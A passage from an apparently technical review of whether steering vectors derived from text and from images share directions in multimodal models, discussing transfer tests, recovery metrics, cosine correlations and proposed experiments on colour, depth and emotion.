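Even when the model retains the information, it may retrieve the wrong item. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL compare each grid in a series with the one a set number of steps back. The models were more accurate with grids written as text than with grids shown as images. When told to look two or three steps back, they often seemed to compare with a fixed recent item instead. In a recall test with several cars, the vector could therefore reflect the latest car rather than the one in the question. Varying the colours of the other cars independently keeps them from contributing consistently to the vector.

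### One model for all three conditions

Instruction against recall is the comparison with the least evidence, because none of these experiments measures it for a visual attribute. The portraits from *Modal Aphasia* would be a good starting point for measuring it together with the other two. After training a unified model on them, a researcher could compute three vectors for the same pair of hair colours:

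| Condition | Inputs to contrast |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Imagine a person with red hair" and "Imagine a person with black hair", followed by the same neutral sentence |
| Image | Portraits with red hair and portraits with black hair |
| Recall | The names of people with red hair and the names of people with black hair, with no picture |

The set contains every combination of the four main attributes, so eye colour, hairstyle and accessories are balanced between the two hair colours. The names are arbitrary, which removes the main problem with strawberries and blueberries, where a different colour always means a different kind of object. The researcher would compute the recall vector once before a request to draw the person and once before a question about them. To test pose, a new set could show half the people sitting and half standing.

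The same names should not appear in the image condition, because both vectors could then reflect the names. Researchers should also compute the instruction and image vectors after training the model on the portraits, since that training changes its weights. A match would show that the model can connect newly learned names to directions it also uses for instructions and pictures. Knowledge from its original training, such as the colour of strawberries, might be stored differently, so it would need its own test.

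## Testing whether the shared direction has the same effect in both modalities

The cosine compares two vectors with each other, but the effect of adding a vector depends on what the later layers do with it. Let f be the strength of the model's preference for red over blue in its output. For a small strength α, adding a vector v to the activations changes f by approximately

Δf ≈ α (g · v)

Here g is the gradient of f, the direction in activation space in which f rises fastest. It can differ between text tokens and image tokens, because the later layers may treat the two differently. At image tokens, the effect of the text vector relative to that of the image vector is

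(g_image · v_text) / (g_image · v_image)

The cosine between the two vectors does not appear in this ratio. Suppose v_image is (1, 0) and v_text is (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. The ratio then depends on the gradient:

| Gradient at image tokens | Effect of image vector | Effect of text vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 |

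Perpendicular vectors can also have equal effects, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do when the gradient points halfway between them. If no later layer uses the image tokens, the gradient at those tokens is zero and adding any vector there has no effect.

### The transfer test

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on their three unified models. For red and blue, testing a text vector on images takes six steps:

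1. Compute one vector from the sentences and another from the pictures, at the same layers.
2. Add the text vector while the model writes, and check that red or blue things appear. If the vector fails here, its failure on images says little about sharing.
3. Have the model draw a neutral scene, such as a car parked on an empty lot, and add the same text vector, unchanged, to the image tokens as the model generates them.
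4. Repeat with positive and negative strengths, up to the point where the pictures break down.
5. Show a judge each steered picture beside the unsteered one, in random order, and ask which is redder or which is bluer.
6. Score the quality of the pictures separately.

The researchers used 20 neutral prompts per concept and five strengths in each direction. For writing, they asked the model to describe its day in the city and include a given subject, such as a parked car. This left the model free to mention colours, moods or sizes.

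The judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was not given the vector or the steering strength. Each question named one of the two poles, chosen at random. If the vector pushed towards red, the right answer was the steered picture if the question named red and the unsteered picture if it named blue. A judge that could only recognise steered pictures would therefore be right half the time. Ties counted as failures. On 320 pairs that three people had also judged, Gemini's agreement with the majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, or 62 percent of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

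Twenty prompts give a success rate with a standard error of up to 0.11, so small differences between concepts mean little. Random questions also leave one error uncorrected. If adding a vector with either sign damages the picture and makes it look more chaotic, the judge's answers will all count as right for the chaotic direction and wrong for the peaceful one, even though the vector gives no control over chaos. The average will be 0.5. Reporting the two signs separately would reveal this error.

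Quality matters because a strong enough push along the direction ruins any output. In text, the judge found the concept most often at about 40 percent of the maximum strength, where fluency had already dropped to roughly three quarters of its normal level. At higher strengths, fluency collapsed. Pictures degraded less, and at 60 percent of the maximum strength their coherence was still about 90 percent of normal.

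### Recovery

To summarise each vector in one number, Zeng and colleagues plot the judge's success rate against strength and take the area under the curve (AUC), scaled so that 1 means success at every strength. They then divide the transferred vector's area by that of the native vector, the one computed in the modality being steered:

recovery = AUC(transferred vector) / AUC(native vector)

A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector steers as well as the native one. But recovery can also be high because the native vector is weak. In the middle layers, native image vectors had an average AUC of 0.83 in UniAR and 0.44 in Emu3.5. Against these averages, a text vector with an AUC of 0.70 in UniAR would have a recovery of 0.84, while one with an AUC of 0.54 in Emu3.5 would have a recovery of 1.23 despite steering less well. The researchers exclude recoveries where the native AUC is below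 0.2.

Gemma-3-27B is a more extreme case. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added object vectors at the tokens where the model writes its answer. They counted a success when the model reported an injected thought and named the object correctly without claiming to see it. At layer 29, image vectors succeeded for 6.7 percent of objects and text vectors for 5.3 percent. That gives a recovery of 1.26, but the difference is only ten objects for image vectors against eight for text vectors, out of 150. At layer 37, image vectors succeeded for 4.7 percent and text vectors for 34.7 percent, a recovery of 0.14. Researchers should therefore report both areas or success rates along with the ratio.

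Recovery also doesn't account for the strength each vector needs. The researchers set a separate range of strengths for each setting, ending just past the point where outputs broke down. For generating pictures, the ranges for text vectors extended to 15 in UniAR, 5 in Emu3.5 and 1.5 in Liquid, compared with 10, 1.5 and 0.5 for image vectors. A recovery of 1 can therefore mean that the text vector has the same effect at up to about three times the strength. Because the area covers the whole range, the text scores also include many outputs that are barely readable. Comparing the vectors only at strengths that keep fluency above, say, 90 percent of normal would exclude those outputs.

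### What transferred in three unified models

The table shows recovery in UniAR's middle layers and the average over all three models and all three ranges of layers.

| Concept | Text vector on images, UniAR | Image vector on text, UniAR | Text vector on images, average | Image vector on text, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
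| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left-right | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Most of the vectors transfer, and text vectors transfer better than image vectors. In UniAR, the averages over the same seven concepts are 95 percent for text vectors and 74 percent for image vectors. The text average drops to 84 percent when it includes left-right, which the image average leaves out.

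Emotion has the most even effect across the two modalities on average, but its average of 0.95 for image vectors applied to text covers values from 0.48 in Liquid's early layers to 1.59 in Emu3.5's late layers. Left-right fails almost everywhere. UniAR's text vector for left-right doesn't even steer text, so its failure on images is not evidence that the model keeps the two modalities separate.

A vector can steer the other modality well even when it steers its original modality poorly. In Liquid's middle layers, the text vector for colour steers text too weakly for the researchers to report a recovery for text, yet it steers images almost as well as the native image vector does (0.96). The writing task may explain the weak effect on text, since a description of a day in the city can easily mention a car without giving its colour.

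Emu3.5 and Liquid do less well on a second measure, which does not involve the judge's question. For each unsteered picture, the researchers made one edit towards each pole and used DreamSim to measure which edit the steered picture resembled more. On a scale where 50 is halfway, pictures from Emu3.5 and Liquid moved by only a few points. UniAR's moved furthest, except for left-right and for size under the text vector, even though that size vector had a recovery of 0.73 on the judge's measure. DreamSim compares whole pictures, so it may miss a change that is obvious to a judge asked about that specific change.

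According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, Wang and Li (2026) found that text vectors transferred well to image generation, but image vectors did not steer text well. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which generates language and images with separate weights, and they scored answers to closed questions instead of free writing. They also built both kinds of vector from text inputs, so the study did not directly test vectors taken from pictures.

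A transferred vector can also change things that are only associated with the concept. Zeng and colleagues built a text vector from colloquial to formal language, using pairs such as "I gotta go" and "I need to go". Adding it while UniAR generated pictures produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. A vector from English to French produced mansard roofs and vintage cars, and also made people look more feminine. The translated pairs did not differ in what they described, so the model evidently associates French with these things. A judge asked only how French the pictures looked would have missed the change in the people, so the test for colour should also check whether cars get faster or more expensive as they get redder.

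### Does the cosine predict transfer?

If similar directions have similar effects, concepts with a higher cosine between their text and image vectors should transfer better. Zeng and colleagues tested this with seven concepts (all except left-right) in three ranges of layers, which gives 21 points per model. The table shows the rank correlation between cosine and recovery, and between cosine and the transferred vector's AUC alone.

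| Model and direction | Cosine and recovery | Cosine and transferred AUC |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, text vector on images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, image vector on text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5, text vector on images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, image vector on text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, text vector on images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, image vector on text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

When the researchers pooled the models and averaged the two directions, the correlation was 0.38. They point out that in each model, the correlation is clear in the direction where native steering works best, which gives recovery a reliable denominator. This can explain why the negative correlations for Emu3.5 and Liquid become positive when the researchers leave out the denominator. It is a weaker explanation for image vectors on text, where leaving out the denominator lowers the correlation from 0.47 to 0.04 in Emu3.5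 and from 0.69 to 0.35 in Liquid. Much of the apparent link there seems to come from native text vectors being weaker where the cosine is high.

That leaves UniAR's text vectors as the only case with a strong correlation on both measures. Even this result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) would make it seem, because the 21 points come from only seven concepts, each measured at three ranges of layers. If the three ranges added no independent information, there would effectively be seven points, and a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

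Recovery is also not very sensitive to differences between vectors, which limits how well anything could predict it. In a separate experiment on text generation, the researchers averaged each text vector with a random direction of the same length. The mixture has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original vector, but its AUC was 0.50, which is 89 percent of the original's 0.56. A diluted vector can reach nearly the same score because the test includes higher strengths. The image vectors scored 0.47 in that experiment, less than the mixture. A recovery near 0.9 therefore does not require the transferred vector to be equivalent to the native one.

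### Depth and colour in UniAR

In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for depth have a cosine of 0.03, but the text vector recovers 0.85 of the native effect on images and the image vector recovers 0.96 of it on text. The colour vectors have a much higher cosine, 0.60, but the image vector recovers only 0.47 of the native effect on text.

For colour, the overlap between the text and image vectors is large enough to explain the transfer to images. At its maximum strength of 15, the text vector moves the activations 0.60 × 15 = 9 units along the image vector, close to the image vector's maximum of 10. For depth, the same calculation gives 0.45 units, less than a quarter of the lowest strength tested for the image vector, so the text vector can't be working as a weaker copy of the image vector.

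One of several other possible explanations is that both vectors contain a small shared part that produces the whole effect. If the remaining parts are orthogonal to each other, a cosine of 0.03 still allows a shared part with √0.03, or about 0.17, of each vector's length. That part could steer both modalities if the later layers were very sensitive to it and ignored the rest of each vector.

Later layers may also convert two different vectors into the same change before the model produces its output. To test this, a researcher could add each vector separately at layers 16 to 19, record how the activations change at layer 28, and compute the cosine similarity between the two changes. A high value would show that the two directions converge after the point where they were measured.

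Alternatively, the two vectors may have different effects that both count as success. For example, the image vector for depth may mostly represent the subject filling the frame, while the text vector mostly represents the subject being close by. A judge asked which picture shows something nearer would accept either a bigger subject or a closer viewpoint. Measuring how much of the frame the subject covers, and asking separately about size, would help distinguish the two effects. Colour is a better attribute for the test because it is less open to this ambiguity.

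### Text vectors at the image tokens of a VLM

A VLM does not generate pictures, so the researcher instead tests transfer by adding the text vector at the tokens of an input picture and checking whether the model describes the picture differently. Published results appear to conflict.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used vectors from text-only language models to steer VLMs built on those models. In their simplest demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a vector for red at the image tokens of layer 20. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only model. As they increased its strength, the model's answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. A vector that only promoted the word "red" would not obviously favour "orange"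 first, so the sequence suggests that the vector changed the colour the model represents.

Gan and colleagues used vectors for whole topics in their main experiments. To get a vector for spatial relations, they averaged the activations at words that express such relations and subtracted the average over other words in the same sentences. This table shows the percentage of spatial questions about pictures that each VLM answered correctly, depending on where they added the vector.

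| Model | No vector | Text tokens only | Image tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Steering the text tokens, either alone or together with the image tokens, gave the largest gains, of 7.3 points. Steering the image tokens alone changed the score by −0.7 to 3.3 points. Every percentage is consistent with a test set of 150 questions, in which case 3.3 points is five questions. For counting, steering the image tokens worked slightly better, with gains of 1.3 to 2.7 points against 0.7 for text tokens. The improvement on visual questions is therefore mostly evidence that text vectors still work on text tokens after a language model has learned to take images, and weaker evidence that text and images share a direction. Like the task vector for food colour,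 a vector for spatial relations in general does not specify the answer, so it may only make the model use information it already has.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues set Gemma-3-27B a harder task. They showed it a plain grey picture and asked what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought. Text vectors for objects never made the model report the object when added at the image tokens. At high strengths, the model reported an injected thought in 50 percent of trials, but random directions of the same size had the same effect in 49 percent. It often claimed to see something generic, such as a cat. The same text vectors did work at the answer tokens, so the vectors themselves were not the problem. Image vectors added at the image tokens of layer 21 made the model report the object in 47 percent of trials.

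The emotion study by Xing and colleagues (September 2026) found the opposite. They added emotion vectors at the image tokens while three VLMs processed images of faces, and measured how the log-probability of each emotion word changed. In Qwen3-VL, the image vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 140, and lowered those of the other five emotions by 1.43. Subtracting the vectors reversed the pattern. Text vectors had similar effects in all three models, although their cosine similarities with the image vectors were at most 0.31.

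The controls make this result more convincing. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing, and neither did vectors of that length perpendicular to the emotion vectors, so the vectors' length was not responsible for the effect. Steering was also selective. In Qwen3-VL, it changed the model's judgement of emotion for 47 percent of the faces and its judgement of gender for 2 percent.

| | Gan and colleagues | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
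|---|---|---|---|
| Models | PaliGemma2 (3B and 10B), Idefics3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Ministral-3-8B |
| Text vector | A topic, from words in sentences | An object, from the last token of a prompt | An emotion, from the tokens of stories |
| Picture | Scenes with a question | Plain grey | Faces |
| Layer and strength | Layer 20 in the colour example, where red led above a strength of 75 | Several of each, none successful | Two-thirds of the way through, at half the average activation length |
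| Outcome | Correct answers | Names the object | Log-probability of the emotion word |
| Effect at image tokens | Small gains, clear change of colour | None specific to the object | Similar to image vectors |

Differences in how the outcome was measured could explain much of the disagreement. If the probability of saying "pizza" when shown a grey image is one in a million, multiplying it by 140 raises it to only about one in 7,000, and the model will still almost never say it. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' vector for camera height left UniAR's free writing almost unchanged. When the model had to complete "The shot was taken from", the vector raised the probability of "below" from 3.7 to 12.8 percent, but "below" was still not the most likely word. The form of the question also matters. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added image vectors for absent objects to real photographs, 87 percent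 of captions mentioned the object. But when asked directly whether the object was there, the model said yes about 12 to 19 percent of the time, hardly more than with random directions.

The pictures also differ in how much the vector has to add. A face already has an expression, and the yellow-orange image already has a colour close to red. A grey image has no object to modify, so the vector has to supply one. The source of the vector may matter too, because the object vectors came from the last token of a prompt and the emotion vectors came from the tokens of stories.

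The choice of model is a less satisfying explanation, because emotion vectors also worked in Gemma-3-27B, the model in which the object vectors failed. Xing and colleagues took these emotion vectors from three other models, averaged them over stories and pictures, and converted them to Gemma's coordinates. If they added the vectors at their standard depth, they did so well after the layers at which the text positions had stopped taking information from the image in the grey-image experiments. The model may use image tokens in later layers when the image shows a face, or steering may again have changed the log-probabilities too little to alter an answer.

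An experiment on Gemma-3-27B could settle most of this. A researcher would compute text vectors for red and blue, once from the colour word and once from the last token of a prompt, and add each at the image tokens of green cars and of plain grey images. The researcher would record the colour the model names and the log-probabilities of "red" and "blue", then repeat everything with colour vectors computed from images and with random vectors of the same length. Image-derived vectors already changed the reported colour of most real objects in Savietto and colleagues' experiments, so a strong one should be available for comparison.

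### Which part of the vector does the work

Xing and colleagues next tested whether a small shared part of each emotion vector could produce its whole effect. They aligned the emotion vectors from their three models and seven sources of text and images, averaged them, and took the subspace that these averages span. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's original vectors into the part inside this subspace and the remainder. The cosine between an original vector and its shared part averaged about 0.6, so the shared part makes up a little over a third of the squared length. Adding only the shared part raised the matching emotion slightly more than adding the whole vector did, while adding only the remainder had almost no effect.

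Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity and still steer the model in similar ways, because most of each vector may have no effect. The same split would be worth trying on UniAR's depth vectors. The subspace should come from different sentences and pictures than the vectors being tested, so that it does not fit their noise.

Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses it. To test that, a researcher has to remove the direction and see whether the model performs worse. When Xing and colleagues removed the span of the six emotion vectors from the activations, the models were much worse at recognising emotions than when a random subspace of the same dimension was removed. A cross-modal version for colour would remove the red-blue direction found in text while the model processes images of cars. If the model then confused red and blue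 cars but could still tell a car from a bus, it would be relying on the text direction to recognise colour in images.

Even if the vector transfers, the model could use different components to compute the colour in each modality. A circuit is the set of attention heads and other parts of a network that carry out a particular task. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that multimodal language models often use separate circuits for the same task in text and in images. One set of components could derive red from a word and another from pixels, and both could write the result in the same direction for later layers to use. Adding a steering vector supplies that result directly and skips the components that would normally compute it. To study those components, a researcher could disable the text circuit for colour, check whether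 the model still names the colour of a car in a photograph, and then repeat the transfer test. If the model still named the colour but the text vector no longer worked on image tokens, the vector's effect would depend on components of the text circuit that the model does not need to name the colour from the photograph.
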